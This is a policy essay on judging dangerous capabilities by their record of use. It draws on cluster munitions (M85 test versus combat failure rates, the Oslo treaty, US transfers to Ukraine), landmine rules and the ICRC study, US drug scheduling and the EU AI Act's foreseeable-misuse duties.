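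The philosopher Kevin Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, compares five answers to Hooker's question. One, which he had proposed earlier, weights each level of acceptance by how likely it is. He extends the idea to teaching and enforcement, where the result may differ slightly from the plan. In one of his tables, a code is worth 10 under the teaching method that suits it best, but that method has only a 10% chance of resulting. Weighted by the chances of all four methods, the code is worth 2.8, while a rival whose best score is 8 is worth 6.4.

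Weighting by likelihood is surely right for a regulator. Hooker was designing a moral code for all of humanity, and nobody has much data on how that would go. A regulator usually deals with a known group of users and can find out how they have treated similar rules.

### The burden of proof at Oslo

When the evidence about users is too thin for a confident estimate, the result depends on who has to prove what, as it did with cluster munitions. In 2006 governments were discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus treaty under which states later held talks on autonomous weapons. Borrie and Cave reported that many experts did not consider cluster munitions inherently indiscriminate. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wrote in the same issue of the journal that "no serious actors" wanted to prohibit every kind, and he sought a ban on "unacceptable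 types". Under that approach, critics would have had to make a separate case against each type.

Norway then began separate talks, now known as the Oslo process. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to prohibit, by the end of 2008, cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase left open whether all cluster munitions cause such harm. In *Unacceptable Harm*, his history of the negotiations, Borrie (2009) titles the chapter on the following months "Shifting the burden of proof". The negotiators worked from a draft that defined cluster munitions broadly and left space for exceptions. A government that wanted to keep a particular type had to persuade the others to exempt it.

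The M85 was the leading candidate for an exemption because it was built to self-destruct if it failed to explode on impact. Its defenders relied on the makers' test results. In December 2007, as delegates met in Vienna, King and colleagues published their survey of how the bomblets had performed in Lebanon, and by then it was up to the defenders to explain why those results differed from the tests. At Dublin the following May, the negotiators did not exempt the M85. They excepted only a narrow class of weapons with a few large submunitions that each seek out a single target. In December 2008, two years after Støre had said that nobody serious wanted to go so far, ninety-four states signed the treaty.

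Borrie calls himself a "relative insider", and the Norwegian government paid for his book, although he insists that the government wanted independent research. He carried out or drew on more than 90 interviews, including with soldiers and diplomats. A historian less sympathetic to the ban might put more emphasis on the absence of the United States, Russia and China. Because they stayed out of the process, the burden of proof fell on governments that mostly had less to lose.

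There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the side with most of the information. Armies know what they fired and where, and manufacturers have the test results, while deminers see only what is left on the ground. Armies and manufacturers have good reason to withhold their data if critics must prove harm, but they have a reason to publish it if a weapon is banned unless they can defend it.

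The drawback is that a government may ban a safe design before anyone has had a chance to show that it is safe in use. This was easier to justify at Oslo because the weapons already had a long and bad record. A government that puts the same burden of proof on a completely new capability has no record to appeal to, so it is making the worst-case argument instead.

### Practice in European and American law

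The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to assess the risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its instructions tell recruiters to read every application. The company can easily foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top ten. The Act requires it to include the risk of resulting unfairness in its assessment and take suitable measures against it, perhaps by changing the design, even though the recruiters would be ignoring its instructions. The Act also requires suppliers to consider how much knowledge and training their customers are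 likely to have.

A supplier can forecast a system's risks in practice before there is any record of its use. After sale, the supplier has to monitor the system and use what it learns to update the assessment. When the European Commission considers adding a new use to the high-risk list, it has to take into account how far such systems have already caused harm, including harm described in reports to national authorities. The suppliers' duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

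Hooker argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* that nobody can fairly be blamed for following a rule whose bad results they could not have foreseen. By the same reasoning, a supplier that could have foreseen the misuse has much less of an excuse. The weakness of the foreseeability test is that the supplier makes the forecast itself, and a company with a product to sell may be slow to imagine how people will abuse it.

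American drug law relies more directly on the record of use. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. A drug belongs there if it has a high potential for abuse, has no accepted medical use in the United States, and lacks "accepted safety" for use under medical supervision. Officials must also consider the history, current pattern, scope, duration and significance of the drug's abuse.

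Drug law therefore gives the two kinds of safety different effects. Fentanyl has killed a great many people, but anaesthetists use it safely every day, so it is in Schedule II, where doctors can still prescribe it under tight controls. Proof that a drug is safe and useful in competent hands keeps it out of Schedule I, the nearest thing to a complete ban, but does not exempt it from restriction.

In 2014 the Drug Enforcement Administration moved common painkillers containing hydrocodone, including Vicodin, from Schedule III to Schedule II. The agency was responding to years of abuse, overdoses and diversion to illegal sale. The pills had not changed, and they still worked for patients who took them as directed. Patients could no longer get refills without a new prescription. Pharmacies filled about a fifth fewer prescriptions for the drugs over the next year, presumably because the change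 both prevented some abuse and left some pain untreated.

Schedule I controls make research slow and expensive, so it is hard to gather the evidence of safe use that might get a drug moved out of Schedule I. Any restriction based on the record of use can have this effect unless regulators allow supervised trials.

### Old designs and the worst users

Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge*, a history of the cluster munitions ban, answers a common defense of a capability, which is that its record reflects old designs in the hands of the worst users. It reports that technical improvements never eliminated the harm to civilians. In every conflict with cluster munitions that Human Rights Watch investigated, armies had used them where civilians were present. Less brutal armies used them too, including NATO forces in the former Yugoslavia and American and British forces in Iraq.

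Improvements that fail to eliminate a harm may still greatly reduce it. An old record's relevance to a new design depends on why the harm occurred. If the product failed, the record goes out of date once engineers fix the fault, as when a better fuze reduces the number of bomblets that fail to explode. But a better fuze does not stop a commander from firing bomblets into a town, so evidence of careless use remains relevant for as long as the users and their incentives stay the same.

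New designs also do not take old ones out of circulation. Støre worried that rich countries would buy better cluster munitions and dump their outdated ones on the world market. The worst weapons would then have ended up with armies that had less money for training and for clearing up afterwards.

### Biased reports

A second complaint is that reported cases are a biased sample. Journalists and campaigners look for harm, and a weapon that lands in an empty field is rarely reported, so the rate of misuse cannot be calculated from these cases. Human Rights Watch's finding about every conflict it investigated is open to this criticism, since an organisation that investigates abuses is unlikely to visit a war without any.

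A file of bad cases can still provide a minimum for total harm. If investigators have confirmed 1,000 injuries, there were at least 1,000, however they chose where to look. A government that thinks those injuries outweigh the capability's benefits already has a case for restricting it, provided that the restriction would prevent most of the injuries. If it thinks the benefits are greater, it also needs a survey of ordinary use.

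### Those who ignore the ban

The objection that a ban restrains only those who obey it is harder to answer, because it follows from the argument's own reasoning. Anyone who judges permission by what users would actually do has to judge a ban the same way, without assuming that everyone would obey it. In 2010, for example, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to crush and inject. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that many users had switched to heroin, and that the reformulation explained much of the later rise in heroin deaths.

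Careless users are often law-abiding. A hospital that trusts a diagnostic tool too much would stop using it if the law required, but a fraudster would probably carry on. The case for a ban therefore depends on the record of the users who would obey it. In the invented example of an AI tool with 1,000 misuses a year, suppose that criminals who would ignore a ban commit 900 of them. The ban would then prevent at most 100 misuses, while ending most of the nearly ten million harmless uses. If careless businesses were responsible for the 900 instead, the case for the same ban would be much stronger.

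Supporters also expect a ban to affect some of those who reject it. If fewer countries make and sell a weapon, armies without their own factories will find it harder to buy. Human Rights Watch hopes that growing stigma will discourage use even by governments that have not joined the treaty. These are predictions about behaviour and need as much evidence as a manufacturer's claim that its customers will be careful.

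A restriction can also harm those who obey it when others do not. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker 2020) discusses a person who makes sacrifices for the environment when nobody else does, and so achieves nothing. Derek Parfit answered that good rules have to work at different levels of acceptance, and would not require sacrifices that do no good. Giving up cluster munitions passes this test fairly easily, because each army that stops using them spares the civilians it would have hit, whatever other armies do. Giving up a capability that people need for defence may not pass it. If network defenders give up a powerful AI model and attackers keep it, everybody could be less safe.

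## Cluster munitions: whether tests predict performance in war

The M85 bomblet allows an unusually direct comparison between safety in principle and safety in practice. Norwegian soldiers fired thousands of M85s on a test range and counted the duds, the bomblets that failed to explode. Deminers counted the M85 duds left in Lebanon and found a failure rate about ten times as high.

### From the gun to the ground

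The M85 is a bomblet that gun crews fire in 155-millimetre artillery shells, each holding 49 of them in stacks. Before firing, the crew sets a time fuze to open the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge pushes the bomblets out through the base, and the shell's spin scatters them over an area up to 200 metres across. Each bomblet weighs about 290 grams. When it explodes, it drives a jet of copper downwards that can pierce about 10 centimetres of armour, and throws out about 1,200 fragments, which are likely to kill anyone within about 10 metres.

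The bomblet has to be inert in the gun and ready to explode when it lands, so it arms itself on the way down. The spin forces a locking pin outwards. A ribbon unfurls behind the bomblet, steadying it and unscrewing the striker, a metal point that holds a small slide in place. The slide then moves across and brings the detonator under the striker. When the bomblet hits the ground, the striker drops onto the detonator.

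The self-destruct mechanism is a second way of setting off the same detonator. As the slide moves, it lights a slow-burning charge that should reach the detonator 15 seconds later, usually five to seven seconds after the bomblet has landed. King and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The charge can set off the detonator only if the bomblet has fully armed, so it cannot destroy a bomblet whose arming stopped halfway. And if the detonator is faulty, both mechanisms fail.

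### Why bomblets fail

According to the same study, at least 20 things can go wrong before either mechanism is ready to work. The spin that arms the bomblets can also damage them. Each bomblet's fuze sits in the hollow base of the next, and a bomblet that leaves the shell at an angle can crush its neighbour's fuze and jam the slide. This happens more often when the shell spins faster, as it does when the crew uses more propellant to reach a distant target. In Norway, the failure rate rose once the spin passed about 160 turns a second, and a long-barrelled gun firing its largest charge can spin a shell at more than 200.

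Bomblets also collide in the air and tear off each other's ribbons, and occasionally one explodes early and hits others with fragments. Mud, snow or thick vegetation can cushion the landing so that the striker does not hit hard enough. Ribbons catch on branches and leave armed bomblets hanging in trees. The slow-burning charge deteriorates with age. A tired crew may set the time fuze wrongly or misjudge the height of a hillside, and the shell then opens too low for the bomblets to arm.

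Most of these problems affect an ordinary artillery shell much less. It weighs more than 40 kilograms, has no ribbon, and will usually hit even soft ground hard enough to explode. Test results therefore probably predict performance in war less well for bomblets than for larger ammunition.

### The tests at Hjerkinn

British commanders who used M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% would fail. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked near Basra afterwards, recalled finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean a failure rate of 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records.

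Shells carrying bomblets made up 40% of Norway's artillery ammunition, and in 2004 Norway told other governments that it would accept a failure rate of at most 1%, whatever the climate or terrain. In earlier tests, 2.3% of British M85 bomblets and 2.04% of Norwegian ones had failed. In the autumn of 2006 the defence minister ordered a much larger trial at Hjerkinn, a range in the mountains, where the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets. Sensors recorded the time and position of each explosion, and 104 bomblets did not explode, a failure rate of 1.11%.

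| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjerkinn, smaller propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Hjerkinn, larger propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The publicly reported average of 1.11% partly reflects how many shells the army fired with each charge. The M85 would have met Norway's limit if the army had used only the smaller charge, but would have exceeded it by nearly half with only the larger one.

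The range at Hjerkinn is flat, hard gravel, where impact fuzes work best, so the self-destruct mechanism was needed for only 35 bomblets. It destroyed 26 of them and failed to destroy 9. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%. The trial therefore gave a lot of evidence about the impact fuze but very little about the self-destruct mechanism, the safety feature on which the argument for the M85 rested.

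A more realistic trial would be hard to run. Soldiers would have to dig armed bomblets out of mud or deep snow, and engineers could never test every combination of weather, ground and bomblet age. Good measurement also tends to require the conditions in which bomblets work best. At Hjerkinn, the army stopped testing for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise interfered with the sensors.

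### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel did not release its firing records, so King and colleagues worked out how many bomblets it had fired from the remains on the ground. Each shell drops its base section and an aluminium pusher plate near the bomblets, while the empty casing flies on and makes a crater farther ahead. The researchers mapped these remains, the duds and the small holes left by exploded bomblets. Where the pattern was clear, they could count the shells and multiply by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Deminers searched the surface by eye and used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres.

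The researchers made cautious choices where the evidence was unclear. At the first site near Aytarun they found four base sections, one of which had probably come from a neighbouring strike. They still assumed four shells, which gives a failure rate of 9.6% rather than the roughly 13% that three shells would give. At Bafliyah they left out three other shells that had hit the ground unopened or had opened too low. Including them would have given a failure rate of 25% for the whole site.

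They studied three more sites where they could not count the shells, but could use the number of duds to estimate how many shells a given failure rate would imply. At one site, about 20 duds lay in a 50-by-50-metre square. A failure rate of 1% would mean that about 40 shells had hit that square, but there was no sign of such a heavy bombardment.

A larger share of the duds had armed in Lebanon than in the tests. At Hjerkinn, 95 of the 104 duds (about 1% of all the bomblets) had not armed, and 9 (about 0.1%) had. In Lebanon, roughly half the duds from shells that had opened normally were armed, so armed and unarmed duds each made up about 5% of the bomblets. Failure to arm was therefore about five times as common in Lebanon as in the tests, but failure of both fuzes in an armed bomblet was about fifty times as common. The self-destruct mechanism did worst in the situation that the tests had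 hardly examined.

### How far to trust the survey

The sample has a built-in bias, as King and colleagues acknowledge. If every bomblet in a shell exploded, there was nothing for anyone to report, and the strike could not enter the survey. But the bias is probably too small to explain the result. If the true failure rate had been 1%, about 61% of shells would have left no duds at all. The other 39% would have left about 1.3 each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6%, which is still far below 10%. (This assumes that bomblets fail independently of one another. If a few shells were much worse than the rest, the bias would be larger.)

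The small size of the survey is a more serious weakness. All three firm rates together come from only eight shells, and the 12.2% comes from a single one. The researchers did not set out to estimate an average for every M85 fired in Lebanon, so it would be a mistake to cite their 10% as one. At another site the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British demining charity, estimated a failure rate of only 1.5% to 3%, although it expected a fuller search to turn up more duds. The survey is strong evidence that the failure rate was well above 1% in several places, but it gives only a rough idea of how far above.

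It also does not show why the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon than in Norway. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly good, with mostly hard ground, fine weather and trained crews who were not under fire. The crews may have used more propellant than the Norwegians did. Their bomblets dated from 1990 and were about twice as old as those at Hjerkinn, although King and colleagues doubt that age mattered much. The olive trees caught many bomblets, which may partly explain the difference.

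Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the negotiations for a ban, paid for the study. One of the three authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation that wanted a broad ban. Another worked for the Norwegian military's research institute, whose main client stood to lose 40% of its artillery ammunition. The funding is a reason to check the work carefully, which is fairly easy because the study sets out its assumptions for each site.

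### "Hazardous" duds

Some of the makers' claimed rates were even lower. Israel Military Industries, which developed the M85, told an Australian Senate committee in 2007 that the bomblet's "hazardous dud rate" was 0.06%, and compared this with reported rates of 20% to 40% for older American bomblets.

The comparison was misleading, because a hazardous dud rate counts only duds that had fully armed. King and colleagues give the example of a test in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%. In 2007 Germany proposed international rules that would have allowed bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" below 1%, so a type that failed 7% of the time could have passed.

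The measure is flawed because unarmed duds are not always harmless. The Norwegian military's research institute expected to confirm that they were harmless, and ran unarmed duds from the 2006 trial in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 M85s, 18 exploded. It also found that one light hammer blow could arm an inert bomblet held by its ribbon, which is worrying in places where children pick up bomblets.

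Even a low failure rate can leave many duds when enough bomblets are fired. One full load from an American rocket launcher contains 7,728 bomblets, so a 1% failure rate would leave about 77 duds. The estimate of 40,000 duds in Lebanon also assumes a 1% failure rate, which is what the weapons' makers promised. The UN-backed centre that coordinated the clearance thought that about 25% of all the bomblets had failed, leaving perhaps a million duds, most of them from older American types.

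### The American case for a technical fix

The United States did not join the treaty, and its officials argued for "technological fixes" that would make the weapons harmless after a war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), they say that one cluster munition can hit many targets over a wide area, so a small force can use fewer guns and aircraft to hold off a larger one. In 2008 a State Department official said that cluster munitions provided up to half of tactical artillery and rocket fire in some cases, and that American forces could not fight without at least the option of using them.

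Officials also said that without cluster munitions, most armies would fire many more unitary shells, which hold a single large explosive charge, and would probably destroy more infrastructure. *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (Miles, 2008) reports the Pentagon's example of an enemy who puts a military target on the roof of an occupied building. Bomblets might destroy the target and spare the people below, but a large bomb would probably kill them.

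This is a good argument about damage during a battle, but a much weaker one about the unexploded munitions left afterwards. If an army needs ten unitary shells to replace one cluster shell with 72 bomblets, and 10% of both shells and bomblets fail, the unitary shells leave one dud and the cluster shell leaves about seven. Bomblets are also easier to pick up than a heavy shell buried in the ground.

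In 2008, soon after the Dublin conference agreed on a ban, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed the American alternative. After 2018, US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than about 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and no commander could waive the rule. The Pentagon reversed the policy in November 2017. Commanders could go on using the old weapons in extreme situations, and would keep them until enough replacements were available, with no date set. The Pentagon said it had spent too little on replacements while potential enemies had grown more capable. Officials also cited the risk of war with North Korea.

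The military had made some progress on the technical fix by then. The Army had stopped buying one rocket warhead because up to 5% of its bomblets failed, and it later bought a replacement that scatters metal fragments with no explosive in them. That replacement casts doubt on the Pentagon's claim in 2008 that cluster munitions had no alternative. But the reversal shows the risk of permitting a dangerous product on the promise of a safer one. The government could easily make that promise when the deadline was ten years away, and it was free to withdraw it later.

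Congress wrote a stricter rule for exports. Since 2010 its spending laws have barred transfers of cluster munitions unless the bomblets, "after arming", leave no more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". Covering that range comes close to requiring safety in practice, since a test on gravel alone could not satisfy the rule. But the words "after arming" arguably create the same flaw as the hazardous dud rate, because they could leave bomblets that never arm out of the count.

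### Shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 President Biden approved cluster shells for Ukraine, using a legal power to set aside the 1% rule. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said that fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail, citing five tests between 1998 and 2020. Critics had reason to doubt that this rate would hold in combat. The bomblets were M42s and M46s, the same types that made up much of what Israel fired into Lebanon. The Congressional Research Service reports that manufacturers generally claim failure rates of 2% to 5% for bomblets in American stocks, but mine-clearance specialists often report 10% to 30%.

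An American shell of this kind holds 72 or 88 bomblets, depending on the model. For a shell with 72, the expected number of duds depends on the chosen failure rate as follows.

| Failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds per shell | Duds per 100,000 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | US export limit | 0.7 | 72,000 |
| 2.35% | Pentagon's upper limit, from tests | 1.7 | 169,000 |
| 10% | Low end of deminers' reports | 7.2 | 720,000 |
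| 25% | Estimate for all types in Lebanon | 18 | 1,800,000 |
| 30% | High end of deminers' reports | 21.6 | 2,160,000 |

Kahl said that the United States had "hundreds of thousands" of these shells available, but did not say how many it would send. Depending on which failure rate is right, 100,000 of them could leave fewer than 200,000 duds or more than 2 million, which would endanger Ukrainian deminers, farmers and children.

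The administration had other arguments besides the 2.35% dud rate. Ukraine was running out of unitary shells and its allies could not make enough, so the realistic alternative was less artillery fire during a counteroffensive. Kahl also said Russia had probably fired tens of millions of bomblets in the first year of the war, so deminers would have to clear many of the same fields anyway. That lowers the added risk from American bomblets, though each additional dud can still kill somebody and slows the clearance.

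Ukraine also promised in writing not to fire the shells into populated urban areas, and agreed to record where it used them and to clear those areas after the war. It had a strong incentive to keep the promise because it was defending its own citizens on its own land. Some of its strikes were close to the ideal use described by the weapon's defenders. In October 2023, for example, Ukraine reportedly destroyed nine Russian helicopters in one attack on two airfields, using American missiles that carry bomblets.

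The promise warrants caution. Human Rights Watch had reported that Ukrainian forces fired cluster munitions into populated parts of Donetsk in 2014. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that Ukraine was using the American shells responsibly, but the US government had supplied those shells. Careful aim also does not lower the failure rate.

### What the treaty bans and what it exempts

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted at Dublin in 2008, bans the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Article 2 defines these as conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It leaves out munitions that release only flares or smoke, those designed exclusively for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It also exempts any weapon that has all five of the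 following features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The treaty requires all five features, although the Congressional Research Service summarises some of them as alternatives. The M85 has none of them. Its shell holds 49 bomblets, each weighing less than a third of a kilogram. The bomblets cannot detect anything, and their self-destruct mechanism works by burning rather than electronically.

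The negotiators could have set a maximum failure rate, as the Americans did, but such a rule would have relied on the tests that the war in Lebanon had discredited. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any. The two kinds of rule can also disagree about the same weapon. The US Air Force's CBU-105 bomb meets the American limit of 1%, but it has too many submunitions for the exemption because it releases ten canisters holding a total of 40 small warheads.

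Article 2 does give some weight to in-principle safety. It permits some weapons that scatter explosives on the basis that their design keeps harm acceptably low, without requiring a long record of use in war. Hardly any such record existed in 2008. King and colleagues noted that these weapons cost too much for anyone to fire enough of them to prove a low failure rate.

But the exemption is a cautious concession because it limits the number of submunitions per munition. The European shells that qualify, such as Germany's SMArt 155, carry only two. If both failed every time, each shell would leave two duds, about as many as the Pentagon's own figure implies for a shell sent to Ukraine. The exemption therefore keeps the number of duds per shell low even if the test results are badly wrong, which a failure-rate limit for a shell with 72 bomblets cannot do.

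The requirement to detect a single target is more likely to fail in war. It is meant to prevent the other main harm, bomblets falling on everyone in a wide area. It works only if the sensor can tell a tank from a bus in smoke, rain and confusion, but "designed to" describes what the maker intended. On this point the treaty depends on the engineers being right, much as the defense of the M85 depended on its self-destruct mechanism working.

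### The treaty in 2026

The latest casualty figures show why failure rates cannot be the whole argument. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to the annual count by the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group, reported in Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Attacks caused 946 casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117. Bomblets that never failed would have prevented at most those 117 casualties, and might have increased the number caused by attacks, since more bomblets would have exploded at the time.

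A single year in the middle of a war exaggerates this, because duds go on causing casualties after the attacks end. In Laos, leftover bomblets still kill and maim people more than 50 years after the bombing. The total is also a minimum, because many casualties go unreported, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the same findings. MAG (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at nearly 240%. Ukraine had at least 927 of the casualties, and civilians were 87% of those whose status investigators could establish.

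The treaty has 112 members, and observers have not confirmed that any of them has used cluster munitions since joining. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 179 million submunitions. Governments that expected to need the weapons were less likely to join, so the treaty may not explain all of this record. Non-members Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions in 2025 or 2026. Cluster munitions were also used in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but investigators could not establish who used them.

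Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Its defence minister had told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would never use. Russia is not a member, nor are Lithuania's regional allies Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland. A small country that expects a much larger army to invade has a serious reason to want a weapon that lets fewer guns cover more ground. Lithuania would also be firing mostly on its own territory, so, like Ukraine, it would have an incentive to be careful and would have to clear the duds afterwards.

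Lithuania's formal notice of withdrawal also claimed that newer designs with better safety and self-destruct mechanisms "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid responded in September 2025 by reissuing the M85 study by King and colleagues. In a new preface, its secretary general, Raymond Johansen, wrote that manufacturers had developed some new mechanisms since 2008, notably in Russia, but that no cluster munition on the market or in development would change the study's main conclusions. His organisation campaigns for the treaty, so the statement is not neutral. But the makers of the M85 also promised that a self-destruct mechanism would solve the problem, and Lithuania would need results from combat, or at least from tests on soft ground with old stock, to show that newer designs perform better.

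American policy has also moved further from the treaty. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. That December the United States voted for the first time against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia joined it. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, partly through a private company in Bulgaria. Bulgaria is a member of the treaty and has promised never to help anyone transfer cluster munitions.

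The treaty's third review conference was scheduled for 14 to 18 September 2026 in Vientiane, Laos. A draft review prepared for the meeting (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) says the treaty has strengthened the norm against cluster munitions, but acknowledges that countries are joining more slowly, one has left, and governments outside the treaty still make, transfer and use the weapons.

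## Landmines: whether rules of safe use are followed and what a ban changes

Landmines are designed to stay dangerous on the ground, whereas bomblets do so only when they fail. An antipersonnel mine, the kind made for people rather than vehicles, explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or catches its tripwire. Whether it harms civilians therefore depends mostly on what the army that laid it does afterwards.

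Armies have had rules for using landmines safely for decades. NATO's standard procedure tells troops to fence, mark, record and map every minefield. Troops also have a military reason to watch a minefield, because an enemy with enough time can dig a path through an unwatched one. After the war, they can use their maps to remove the mines. Bruner and Hawkins (1998) noted in *Landmines*, a background report for the US Congress, that American doctrine gave clear guidance on mine warfare. A minefield run according to such rules would be about as dangerous to people nearby as an electricity substation. Alternatively, engineers can build mines that destroy themselves within hours or days, before civilians return.

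India and Pakistan came close to following the rules in their wars of 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. Disciplined troops laid the mines and mapped them carefully. Afterwards the two countries shared the maps and soon cleared the minefields, many of which were on farmland that both wanted back. Civilian casualties were reportedly negligible. This account comes largely from an Indian general, who was not a neutral witness, but it is good evidence that armies can use mines without doing much harm to civilians.

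### The Red Cross study of 26 conflicts

In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked a group of military experts about antipersonnel mines. They all agreed that the mines were legitimate, that no alternative existed, and that their own forces used them responsibly. They blamed the growing number of civilian victims on irregular fighters. The ICRC called for a total ban the following month, and later commissioned a study to compare the experts' claims with the historical record.

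The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) examines whether armies marked, mapped and cleared their minefields, and whether the mines made any military difference, in 26 conflicts from North Africa in 1942 to the 1995 border war between Ecuador and Peru. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had been the United Nations' senior adviser on demining, wrote most of it. He drew on public records of mine use that the military historian Geoffrey Best found in major military libraries, testimony from officers of several countries, and his own observations of minefields.

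It found few cases in which armies had followed international law or their own doctrine, and even professional armies often did not. In Korea, Chinese shelling and heavy rain kept destroying the fences around United Nations minefields, and an Australian unit suffered five casualties in an unmarked field that Canadian troops had laid. In Rhodesia, each engineer squadron developed its own way of laying mines, so engineers from one squadron could not safely enter another's minefield.

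Even a properly marked minefield may not stay marked. Villagers in poor countries take fence posts and wire for houses and livestock pens, and plastic signs for roof tiles. Painted stones are often the only markers that nobody wants. In Zimbabwe, people living near the border minefields removed all the fences and signs after independence in 1980. Over the next 15 years or so, the mines killed more than 66 people and maimed about 400.

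The experts who reviewed the study concluded that armies had followed the rules only under demanding conditions. Both sides had disciplined professional forces, the war was short and fairly static, and mines played only a small part in it. The armies had the time and money to maintain the minefields, the land was valuable enough to clear, and political leaders wanted to limit the use of mines.

The study also found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all kinds in Kuwait before the 1991 Gulf War. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two hours. In the Korean War and the Iran-Iraq War, infantry crossed minefields and accepted the losses. Antipersonnel mines could also injure soldiers on the side that laid them and restrict their movements.

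### Weaknesses of the study

The ICRC had already decided to support a ban before it commissioned the study. Its military experts unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions in February 1996, but the panel it had convened two years earlier had unanimously taken the opposite view. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions, but they volunteered to sign and so are not a representative sample of military opinion.

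The evidence about compliance is also likely to overrepresent bad cases. Blagden had no access to classified records, and his work took him to countries that needed help with demining. A minefield that soldiers fenced, guarded and removed a month later leaves few traces. The study therefore does not establish what share of minefields armies managed properly. It does show that failures were common among many kinds of army, so irregular fighters were not the whole problem.

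In comments that the ICRC added to the study, Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, objected that his country's forces had fenced, marked and recorded their minefields in Vietnam, and had cleared them before leaving. But marking a minefield does not stop the enemy from stealing the mines. In 1967 Australian engineers laid more than 20,000 mines in a fenced barrier in Phuoc Tuy province, and the Viet Cong dug up thousands and used them against Australian troops.

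The finding about military value is weaker. Few weapons decide a war alone, and soldiers may reasonably want one that delays an attack for an hour. Histories also seldom record the attacks that a minefield deterred. The study quotes a 1994 analysis for the Pentagon, which concluded that antipersonnel mines would be highly valuable only on "an especially demanding set of assumptions" about future wars. One assumption was that the attacker's infantry would leave their vehicles and attack on foot. This describes much of the recent fighting in Ukraine, though it seemed old-fashioned soon after the Gulf War.

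### The rules of Amended Protocol II

In 1996 governments tried to make mines safer by tightening the rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under Amended Protocol II, an army may lay long-lived antipersonnel mines only in an area that it marks, monitors and fences off from civilians. It must clear the mines before leaving, unless another state takes responsibility for them. Every antipersonnel mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find it. Unlike the original protocol, the amended version also covers civil wars, where most mine use took place.

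An army can't fence in mines that it scatters from aircraft or artillery shells, so the protocol sets numerical limits for them. No more than 10% of the activated antipersonnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup feature that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 can still work after 120 days. Hand-laid mines that meet the same standard don't need a fence.

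The protocol excuses an army from its fencing and clearance duties if enemy action drives it out of the area. The exception is understandable because a retreating army cannot maintain its fences, but mines are most likely to be left unguarded during a retreat. The protocol has no inspectors to check whether a country's mines meet the limits.

American mines need battery power to fire, so they should become inert when the battery runs down. This deactivation feature is better in principle than the self-destruct mechanism in the M85 bomblet, because it doesn't depend on setting off a detonator. The M85's mechanism, which did, performed far worse in Lebanon than in tests.

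### The mines left in Kuwait

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon said the self-destruct feature was 99.99% reliable, which would mean about 12 failures. After the war, Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors for clearance. The American contractor in one sector reported finding 1,977 American mines that had not self-destructed, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

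| Type of mine | Reported used in the war | Duds found in one sector | Duds as a share of reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
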